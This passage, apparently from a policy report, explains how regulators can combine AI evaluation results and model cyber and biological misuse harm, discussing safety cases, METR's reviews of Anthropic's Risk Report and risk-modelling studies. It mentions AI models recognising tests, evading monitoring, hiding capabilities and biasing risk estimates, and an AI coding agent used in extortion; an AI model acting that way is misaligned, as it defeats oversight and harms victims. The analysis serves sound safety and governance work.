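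- The "any" rule catches 0.8 × (1 − 0.125^5), or 80% of dangerous models, instead of 99.8%.
- The "all" rule catches 0.8 × 0.875^5, or 41%, instead of 17%.

More tests of the same kind would never get the "any" rule above 80%, because they would all fail together whenever the software was poor. A regulator would gain more from a second team with different software than from a sixth test by the first team.

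False alarms can overlap too. With five tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the "any" rule stops 5% of harmless models if the false alarms always coincide, and 25% if they never do. The 23% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case, while the 99.8% catch rate under the same assumption is close to the best. A regulator who assumes independence without checking will tend to overestimate both the number of false alarms and the protection the tests provide.

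### Cheap tests first

Under a tiered rule, every model takes a cheap test, and only those that cross its cut-off go on to an expensive one. Suppose a benchmark costs €2,000 per model and flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, while an uplift study costs €500,000 per model and flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. For 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous, running both tests on every model would cost about €50 million. Under the tiered rule, about 33 models go on to the uplift study, and the total cost falls to roughly €17 million.

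If the regulator acts only on models that both tests flag, the tiered rule catches 0.95 × 0.8, or 76% of dangerous models, and stops 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5% of harmless ones. An "all" rule with two tests has the same error rates but costs three times as much. The main danger is that the cheap test will miss a dangerous model, because models that pass it get no further testing. Its cut-off should therefore be low enough that many harmless models also go on to the next stage.

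The imaginary model would go on to the second stage, since its benchmark score is 21 percentage points above that of any earlier model. The uplift study at that stage was inconclusive, and a tiered rule has to specify what happens in that case. Counting "no significant difference" as a pass would reward the company for running a small study. If the true effect were a rise from 30% to 40%, the company would need about 356 people in each group, rather than 30, for an 80% chance of detecting it. The regulator could ask for the larger study or, if that would take too long, require safeguards that assume the effect is real.

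### The Joint Research Centre proposals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published six studies in 2025 on how to classify models under the AI Act. The studies came from a pool of 15 outside experts and don't represent the Commission's position. Together they propose three criteria for systemic risk: capability, performance on safety benchmarks, and reach.

In a study of safety benchmarks, Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger" that combines them with capability benchmarks, but doesn't make clear whether one trigger is enough (an "any" rule) or a model has to set off both (an "all" rule). The final recommendation refers to "a combination" of the two, which suggests an "all" rule. But Vanschoren's main argument for safety benchmarks is that they can identify dangerous models whose general capabilities are unremarkable, and those models would be caught only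 under an "any" rule.

If each of two triggers independently caught 70% of dangerous models and flagged 5% of harmless ones, an "any" rule would catch 91% and flag about 10%. An "all" rule would catch 49% and flag 0.25%. For classification, "any" is the better reading because wrongly excluding a model is worse than wrongly including one. It would also fit the Act, which already has two separate routes to classification.

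The proposed testing procedure is more clearly a tiered rule. In the first tier, every general-purpose model takes a set of cheap capability benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Entry to the second tier follows an "any" rule: a model goes on if it exceeds the capability threshold, shows a warning sign in the quick tests, or is meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure. The second tier consists of more rigorous tests for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

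This would catch some weak but dangerous models that a compute threshold misses. It might still miss the small model tuned to attack water plants, because the first tier has no quick test for hacking. The exception for critical infrastructure would help only if the developer declared what the model was for.

Safety benchmarks may also be too crude to serve as a trigger yet. Vanschoren describes them as immature, with limited coverage and no common standards, and notes that many models fail more than 10% of AI Luminate's prompts. A trigger at a 10% failure rate would therefore classify many models at once, whether or not their failures were related to large-scale harm. Vanschoren also warns that a simple numerical score can't fully describe a model's risk, and recommends red-teaming by human experts alongside the benchmarks.

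Reach, the third criterion, measures how widely people use a model. It belongs in the assessment because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes it, and because even a rare failure happens often when many people use a model. But reach doesn't measure what a model can do. Adding it to an "any" rule would cover popular but harmless models. Adding it to an "all" rule would exempt a dangerous model with only a few hundred users, who might include the people most likely to misuse it. Regulators could more safely use reach to decide which models to examine first.

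### Weighted indexes

To build a weighted index, a regulator puts every result on the same scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. The total is easy to publish and compare, but a low score in one area can cancel a high score in another.

Suppose testers rate two models from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely dangerous) on four dangers. One model scores 10, 10, 10 and 90, which averages 30. The other scores 40 on all four, which averages 40. A regulator that set a threshold of 35 for the average would stop the moderately worrying model and release the one that is extremely dangerous in one field. The regulator could reverse the order by giving the severe danger more than 37.5% of the total weight, but would have to know in advance which danger that was.

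A more basic problem in the imaginary file is that someone has to invent the common scale. The benchmark might contribute 82 points, the red team 0 and the uplift study 10, for its 10-point difference. The risk estimate of 1 in 1,000 could count as 0.1 points, because it is 0.1%, or as 50 points on a logarithmic scale from one in a million (0) to certainty (100). The average is 23 with the first conversion and 35.5 with the second, so a threshold of 30 would lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence.

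*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, which lets users see how much such choices matter. The index, from September 2026, rates 18 models using 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. It covers the four risks that the EU Code singles out, and higher scores mean safer behaviour.

Each model first answers the original item, but the index excludes this result because the model may have seen the item in training. The model then answers versions with different wording, tone or framing, or is asked to reconsider its answer. Finally, it receives the same request in an invented work setting with instructions, documents and a conversation history. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85 on the reworded items to 91 in the work settings, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 69 to 52.

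Users can average the results across every version of each item, or compute a worst-case score, which averages only the model's lowest result on each item.

| Model | Average (rank of 18) | Worst case (rank of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 (1) | 73.2 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 (2) | 73.1 (2) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 85.6 (3) | 68.5 (3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 (4) | 65.4 (5) |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3 (7) | 61.9 (6) |
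| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73.7 (10) | 53.3 (10) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 (11) | 35.8 (13) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 (12) | 50.3 (11) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 (16) | 30.8 (16) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 (18) | 16.2 (18) |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have nearly the same average score, but Llama's worst-case score is more than 14 points lower, so its behaviour depends much more on how a request is worded. Choosing between the average and the worst-case score matters far more for a threshold than for a ranking. No model moves more than two places between the two rankings, but with a pass mark of 60, 16 of the 18 models would pass on the average and only 7 on the worst case.

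Even the worst-case score can hide a severe failure, because it is an average across items. If all 1,188 items counted equally, one catastrophic answer would lower a model's score by less than a tenth of a point. The overall company ratings also average the four risks. xAI and Z.ai have nearly the same rating (59.6 and 59.3), although xAI's models score 10 points higher on cyber offence and 7 points lower on manipulation.

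The dashboard also has a slider for how much a model's general capability should count against it. Emmerson and colleagues combine the safety score, s, with a capability score, c, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

A capable, well-behaved model might have s = 88 and c = 60, and a weaker, less cautious one s = 60 and c = 20. With w = 0, the capable model leads by 88 to 60. With w = 0.5, it trails by 59 to 69. The order changes at a weight of about 0.36. No experiment can establish the correct weight, because it depends on a judgment about how much capability matters.

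The grading seems fairly reliable overall. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, graded the answers that had no fixed key. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Kappa was 0.83 between the AI graders over 12,039 responses, 0.78 and 0.79 between each AI grader and the humans, and 0.82 between the two humans. But the human comparison covered only 95 responses. Just 5 of those concerned loss of control, and Claude refused to grade 12 of the 95. The AI graders agreed less with the humans on manipulation, where kappa was 0.66 for GPT and 0.71 for Claude.

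It is less certain that the rewritten items test the same thing as the originals. A human reviewer compared 96 pairs and found that 83% kept the original harm. Only half of the paraphrased manipulation items did.

Emmerson and colleagues don't present the index as a complete measure of systemic risk or of legal compliance. They acknowledge that experts may disagree about which benchmarks belong to which risk, that coverage is uneven, and that the scores will go out of date as models and safeguards change. Users may miss these limits. In a survey of 21 people who had tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent.

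The index also doesn't measure what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards, which matters for a release decision. GPT-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, averages 83.5, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could reasonably use the index to find models and topics that need a closer look, but shouldn't make the overall score a condition of release.

### Updating a probability

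Probability updating treats each result as evidence for or against one stated hypothesis. The regulator starts with a prior, the probability it assigns before any test to the model being dangerous. The strength of a result is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that result if the model is dangerous divided by the probability of getting it if the model is harmless. If a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.

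The calculation is easiest with odds. A prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19.

- After one alarm with a ratio of 4, the odds are 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or 17%.
- After a second, independent alarm of the same strength, they are 16 to 19, or 46%.
- If the second test merely repeats the first, its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17%.

Partial overlap gives a result in between. Suppose the second test copies the first test's result half the time and is otherwise independent. After one alarm, the chance of another is then 90% for a dangerous model (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% for a harmless one (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The second alarm has a ratio of only 1.5, which raises the probability from 17% to 24%. A regulator who wrongly treated the tests as independent would get nearly twice that figure.

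Unlike the "any" rule, updating also takes account of reassuring results. The hard part is finding the ratios. For the uplift study in the imaginary file, a regulator can calculate one after stating exactly what "dangerous" means. Suppose that earlier trials had fixed novices' success rate without the model at 30%, and that a dangerous model is one that raises it to 45%. With the model, 12 people succeeded and 18 failed, so the likelihood ratio is:

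(0.45/0.30)^12 × (0.55/0.70)^18 ≈ 1.7

The study is then weak evidence of danger. If "dangerous" instead means a model that doubles the success rate to 60%, the same formula gives about 0.17, which is fairly strong evidence against danger. The regulator has to choose the definition before seeing the result, or the study can support either conclusion.

The other ratios in the file are guesses. Suppose a model that is dangerous in the 45% sense is four times as likely as one that isn't to get this benchmark score, and half as likely to get a clean red-team report. Multiplying 4, 1.7 and 0.5 gives about 3.4, which raises a 5% prior to 15%. A 1% prior would rise to 3%, and a 20% prior to 46%. If the experts had already read the other results, their estimate should add nothing, because including it would count the same evidence twice.

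Jackson and colleagues point out that Bayesian networks, diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, can represent such connections, while simpler models treat the parts as independent. But measuring a likelihood ratio directly would take a large collection of AI models already known to be dangerous or harmless, and nobody has one. Until one exists, Bayesian updating is most useful for checking whether someone's confidence follows from their assumptions.

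### Safety cases

In a safety case, a company sets out step by step why its model is safe enough for a particular use. It makes a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. In the imaginary file, the main claim might be that the company can offer the model as a public service without materially helping people who want to attack computer networks. It would need at least four supporting claims:

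1. The filters stop people from getting serious help with an attack.
2. The company will notice and block new ways around the filters.
3. Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without filters.
4. The model won't attack a network when nobody has asked it to.

The red-team report supports the first claim, though only for ten specialists over two weeks. The file has no evidence on the other three. The benchmark score rules out an easier argument, that the model isn't capable enough to help. A regulator can therefore refuse release for a specific reason and tell the company which evidence to provide. This is much more useful than an index score of 35.5. But nobody can calculate how often safety cases lead to wrong decisions, and the company that wants to release the model usually writes them.

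Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its section on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

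Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each line alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic argues that together they make it "very unlikely".

That step is a probability update expressed in words rather than numbers, and it depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are. Suppose the prior is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each line halves the odds. Four independent lines bring them to 1 to 64, a probability of 1.5%. If all four share one weakness and amount to a single line, the odds are 1 to 8 and the probability is 11%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This is a possible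 shared weakness because it would undermine the company's alignment tests and might also undermine its experience with earlier models.

A safety case can also fail, even if its reasoning is valid, when it relies on a false premise about how well a safeguard works. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (the programs that detect forbidden requests).

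### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, and gave METR the internal version of its Risk Report to review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low. They made an overall judgement without applying a formula or a cut-off, and describe the review as "relatively lightweight" because it relied solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of the conclusions changed.

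Jurkovic and colleagues' reasons for judging the risk low matter more than the judgment itself. They thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found that the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on the company, Mowshowitz (2026) says the review questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

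A regulator can't assume that a more capable model is safe because an earlier one was. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, a 1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it tried, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. If a later model is just as well aligned and guarded but has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1 in 40. If its greater ability also helps it evade monitoring, so that safeguards fail 90% of the time, the risk is about 1 in 22. A company whose safety case relies on limited capability should therefore specify the capability level at which the case stops being valid. Above that level, the company would need new evidence about alignment or safeguards.

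Evaluators may disagree on whether a model has reached that level. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger that AI speeds up its own development, again accepts that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The August commentary notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for this danger had saturated, so more of the decision depends on judgement. Three months before the August report, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for the same danger.

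Outsiders have trouble checking such judgements. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access to internal data. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't tell whether they would have weighed it the same way.

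In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to focus on auditing safety cases about loss of control. Companies' claims are too general to verify or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then try the same safety measures, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were too lenient.

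A regulator doesn't need all the evidence to be public. When a company's argument depends on redacted evidence, the European Commission can demand the documents under Article 91 and have its own experts assess them.

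## Turning test results into estimates of harm

An expert who has read every document behind a company's safety case may still conclude only that "the risk is low". To compare that risk with a limit, a regulator needs an estimate of its size, such as an extra $40 million of damage a year. Risk modelling produces this estimate by putting a number on each step from an AI model's abilities to actual harm. A company can then use the result as evidence in its safety case.

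### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a six-step method. Most of the steps come from older industries such as nuclear power. They start by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method. In one example, a criminal gang gets into small companies through flaws in their websites, locks their files and demands a ransom. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, far too many to study, so they keep the ones that are realistic, common in past records or especially likely to change with AI.

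Next they split each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They usually split the probability further, into one for each step of the attack. They have to judge how finely to split it. An expert can more easily say whether a gang will get past antivirus software than whether a whole attack will work. But every split leaves out routes that nobody thought of, and two experts who estimate the same small step may be picturing different attacks.

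The third step is to estimate the baseline harm that attackers would cause without AI. Murray and colleagues rely on incident reports and past frequencies, and have a specialist review each scenario. To test whether reviewers would catch errors, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

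Murray and colleagues then choose key risk indicators, the measurable quantities from which they will estimate the effect of AI. They use benchmarks because these are cheap and apply to many AI models, while an uplift study covers one model and soon goes out of date. In principle, the indicators could also include red-teaming results, uplift studies and incident reports. A benchmark qualifies only if the best AI models still score well below the maximum, researchers accept it as a good measure, and its tasks resemble the step in question.

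No experiment shows how a benchmark score changes the success rate of real criminals, so the fifth step is expert elicitation. The experts take a task from the benchmark and suppose that it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve. They then estimate the probability that a gang with full access to this AI model could write the malware it needs. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to that probability. For each task, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They revise their estimates after a group discussion. A single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

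The last step is to combine the experts' answers by simulation. In each run, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and calculates the harm. The results of many runs form a distribution, which analysts can use to find, for example, a 10% chance that expected annual damage is above $1 billion.

### A worked example

For one scenario, the harm that AI adds in a year is:

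added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × H₀)

N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm per success. The subscript 1 refers to the world with the AI model and 0 to the baseline. The total for several scenarios is the sum of their added harms, provided they don't overlap.

Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The baseline is 20 successes, or $20 million. With the AI model, they make 1,500 attempts and 4% succeed, which gives 60 successes, or $60 million. The AI model therefore adds $40 million a year. If only the number of attempts had risen, it would have added $10 million, and if only the success rate had risen, $20 million. The remaining $10 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

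Improvements also multiply within an attack. If an attack has five steps that must all succeed, and each works 60% of the time, the whole attack works about 8% of the time (0.6^5). If each step works 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 33% of the time (0.8^5). Each step has improved by only a third, but the attack succeeds about four times as often. A regulator who looked at one ability at a time could easily miss this.

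If one of the five steps works only 1% of the time and AI doesn't help with it, the whole attack can succeed at most 1% of the time, however good the model is at the other four. Having more than one way in raises the attackers' chances. If phishing works 40% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 30% of the time, attackers who can try both get in 58% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), assuming the two outcomes are independent.

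### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to state hackers stealing secrets. It takes the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' techniques under 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another.

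The researchers used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench consists of 40 competition-style hacking challenges, and BountyBench consists of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. When the researchers ran their simulations in October 2025, the best AI models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The researchers estimated the harm at that level of ability and the harm if an AI model could reliably solve every task.

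The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They could cover only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because it required 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and had it produce estimates in each role. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

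Estimated harm was higher with 2025 AI models than without them in seven of the nine scenarios, and significantly higher still for models with full marks on both benchmarks. The increases came from different combinations of more attackers, more attempts, a higher success rate and greater damage, and AI didn't consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers. At the 2025 level, the largest increase was in amateur phishing. This is plausible because AI models write good personalised emails, but neither benchmark measures how well a model deceives people. The phishing estimate therefore depends more on the simulated experts' prior assumptions than on the test scores.

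In the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical explanation. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, and the simulated experts replaced some of them with narrower, more symmetric ranges. Cutting off an upper tail lowers the average even if the typical value stays the same. For example, if an attack costs $1 million nine times out of ten and $100 million once, the average is $10.9 million. Replacing that estimate with a symmetric range of $1 million to $3 million raises the typical cost but cuts the average by about four-fifths.

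The researchers could compare the human and simulated experts on ransomware against small companies. For probabilities, the two groups differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the simulated one. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. One human expert gave a value for a world with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The virology experts also greatly overestimated novices' success in the laboratory trial, which is another reason not to treat the human answers as the standard.

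Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers had full use of the AI model's abilities, with no effective safeguards, and that defenders didn't adapt. The leading AI models now also solve nearly all of Cybench, which was part of the future they imagined, so analysts would need a harder indicator and a new round of elicitation.

### A $500 billion baseline

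Anterola and colleagues estimated in dollars the harm from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview if the public could use it freely. Their baseline was a 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate combines surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime and the FBI figure doesn't cover the whole world.

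They divided the baseline among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimated how many extra attempts AI would cause and how many of those would succeed.

| Kind of attack | Baseline harm per year | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Common crime: phishing, malware, payment fraud, ransomware against small companies | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.00 billion |
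| The most sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.90 billion |

The release condition then raises or lowers the total. Anterola and colleagues set the exposure from a public service at 1 and estimated the others relative to it. Downloadable weights are set at 2, because users can copy them, build them into automated tools and remove the safeguards. Vetted access ranges from 0.001 to 0.09, depending on the attacker. An ordinary fraudster will rarely pass an identity check, but a state's hackers may be able to pose as a legitimate security firm.

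| Release condition | Added harm per year | With a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted access | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

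To keep the added harm under $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of a public service's. The figure is about 7% with the lowest baseline and about 0.7% with the highest. Anterola and colleagues present this as a target for auditors, who would need to measure how often false identities pass the checks, how often jailbreaks work and how well the company protects its accounts and weights. This target is probably the most useful part of the calculation, because nobody can tell how well "trusted access" limits exposure without measuring whom it keeps out.

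The dollar figures are much weaker. Anterola and colleagues themselves chose the values for extra attempts and exposure, and adjusted the ten baseline entries to add up to $500 billion. They say so and call the results illustrative. They also calculated single figures instead of running the simulations that Murray and colleagues recommend, so the only range in the table comes from the baseline.

For attacks on large companies, they used a 60% success rate because the AI model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network with no active defenders, in 6 of 10 attempts. Multiplying separate estimates for each step of such an attack gave 8.4%, and they acknowledge the sevenfold gap as an open problem. By their estimate, even an AI model that never completed The Last Ones would add $49.9 billion in harm, nearly all of it from common crime. The estimate therefore provides little support for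 their separate rule that a first completion should trigger stronger safeguards, and they say the rule doesn't depend on it.

Another problem is that they applied the formula only to the extra attempts that AI causes and left the success rate of existing attackers unchanged. In the worked example above, this would count the 500 new attempts at 4%, which is $20 million, and ignore the other $20 million from the original 1,000 attempts. If existing attackers in the first two rows of the table had the same success rates as the new ones, the total would be about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion.

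Anterola and colleagues also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI, even though banks and email providers already use it to detect fraud. This assumption raises the estimate. If defensive AI prevented half of the added common crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Preventing all of it would reduce the total to about $18 billion.

The $1 billion limit is a poor match for these totals. In California's law, it refers to property damage from a single incident. The estimate adds up a year of losses around the world, and its baseline includes what companies spend on security. The phishing entry alone is based on 16 million extra attempts, of which 12% succeed at an average cost of $10,000. That comes to $19.2 billion, even if no single incident causes close to $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion only as an order of magnitude. To apply the legal definition,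 a regulator would need a risk model that estimates the probability of a single very large attack.

### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons but stopped before the calculation. Their first difficulty was setting a baseline, because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the record gives no useful frequency, success rate or average harm. Analysts can correct a bad cybercrime estimate when new incident data arrive, but for biological attacks they can only ask experts how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to succeed, and they have no data to check the answers against.

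They also found no indicator that covered the whole path from idea to attack, was widely accepted by researchers and still left room for better AI models to score higher. Most tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge. Anthropic's trials come closer to the full path, but outsiders can't repeat them. In those trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just under the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. The next version seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the ratios had no confidence intervals, so the trend may be noise.

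The missing evidence matters because a very difficult step limits the overall chance of success. AI models are already good at finding and understanding the information the task requires. If the physical work remains very difficult, further gains in information hardly change the overall chance of success. But Anterola and colleagues warn that this protection may be weakening, because automated laboratories and biological design tools could let AI do some of the practical work. An attacker may also have several ways around a difficult step, and a calculation that includes only one of them underestimates that chance.

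They therefore describe what a threshold would look like once the data exist. It might apply when a structured elicitation, with its uncertainty included, indicated that AI had doubled the chance of success and that the gain came from the difficult physical stages. They were right to leave the number out, because the formula would have produced one from any guesses they put in, and a falsely precise casualty estimate might have ended up in a regulation.

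### Estimating the chance of crossing a threshold

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) start from the decision a regulator has to make. They propose estimating the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a stated risk threshold, instead of adding up the damage from separate scenarios. They do this with a Bayesian network, which shows how the probabilities depend on one another, and illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing.

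In an invented example, the threshold might be $1 billion a year in damage from phishing emails written by AI. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI model can write convincing messages in bulk, and a 50% chance that most companies have good defences against them. If the AI model has the ability, damage crosses the threshold with a probability of 40% when defences are poor and 10% when they are good. Without the ability the probability is 2%. The overall probability is:

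0.8 × (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10) + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 20%

If a reliable survey then finds that most companies have good defences, the probability falls to about 8%, even though the AI model has not changed. The network includes defences from the beginning, whereas Murray and colleagues left changes in defences out of their cyber scenarios.

The two methods differ partly in emphasis, since Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks to combine their estimates. Their approach suits a regulator who wants to know how much damage to expect, or which step of an attack to make harder. A network built around a threshold is a more direct basis for ordering an audit or a pause. But it doesn't by itself show whether damage would exceed the threshold slightly or a hundredfold, and somebody has to choose the threshold first.

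Bayesian networks also quickly become unmanageable. If every fact is either true or false, one that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Standard networks can't contain loops, so they don't represent well a contest in which attackers and defenders respond to each other.

### Disputes over independence, validation and data

Some of the researchers behind both methods held a workshop with 22 experts and published a paper in 2026 on the problems the workshop left open. Jackson and colleagues report in the paper that most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

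Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps gives the right answer if experts estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded, as Murray and colleagues ask them to. The steps don't have to be independent. But people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose that success depends only on the attacker's skill, and that 60% of attackers succeed at all five steps while the rest fail at all of them. An expert who forgets to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded will put each step at 60%, and the calculation will give 8% for the whole attack instead of the true 60%.

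The number of attackers and their success rate are also likely to rise together. Jackson, Raman and colleagues cite a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. AI made the attacks work, and the criminal might not have tried them without it. Suppose AI is equally likely to be a weak aid, with 1,000 attempts and 2% success, or a strong one, with 2,000 attempts and 6% success. The averages are 1,500 attempts and 4% success, as in the worked example, and multiplying them gives 60 successes. The true average is 70, the mean of 20 and 120, because the high number of attempts and the high success rate occur together.

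Accounting for dependence between quantities requires many more estimates. Five quantities have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten have 45. Experts would have to estimate how strongly each pair is related, usually without data, and the added uncertainty may be worse than the error from ignoring dependence. One dependence is probably still worth including, because if testers failed to bring out an AI model's full ability, every estimate based on their tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this failure would matter more than any other number in the calculation.

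Validating a risk model is harder still, because nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past events the way insurers check a flood model against records of floods, and waiting for the data would defeat the model's purpose. The workshop's participants suggested testing parts of a risk model instead. For example, if experts estimate that AI doubles novices' success at one step, an uplift study can test that estimate. Murray and colleagues would like to register predictions before such studies begin. One of their risk models also predicts a large rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI models master BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see that rise in their data, but it would be difficult to attribute it to AI because AI models, defences and criminals' habits all change at the same time.

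Analysts can also vary each input to a risk model and see how much the estimate of harm changes. If doubling an uncertain input hardly changes the estimate, they needn't work much on refining that input. These checks show where better evidence would help most, but a model can pass all of them and still give a wrong estimate.

The participants were dissatisfied with all three sources of data. Benchmarks show whether a model has an ability, but not how often criminals will use it or with what result. Incident databases suffer from selective reporting and seldom record what AI contributed. Few experts understand both AI and the relevant danger. Simulated experts are cheap, but using an AI model to estimate the danger from AI models is circular, and a more capable model might have reasons to bias the estimate. As AI becomes part of ordinary work and crime, analysts will also have fewer examples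 of attacks without AI to use as a baseline.

Workshop participants came closest to agreement on using several risk models for the same question. If the models make different assumptions but reach similar results, a regulator can be more confident in those results. If the results differ, the regulator knows which assumption to examine. This works only if the models are different enough. Three teams that interview the same nine experts and use the same benchmark will tend to agree because they share the same inputs.

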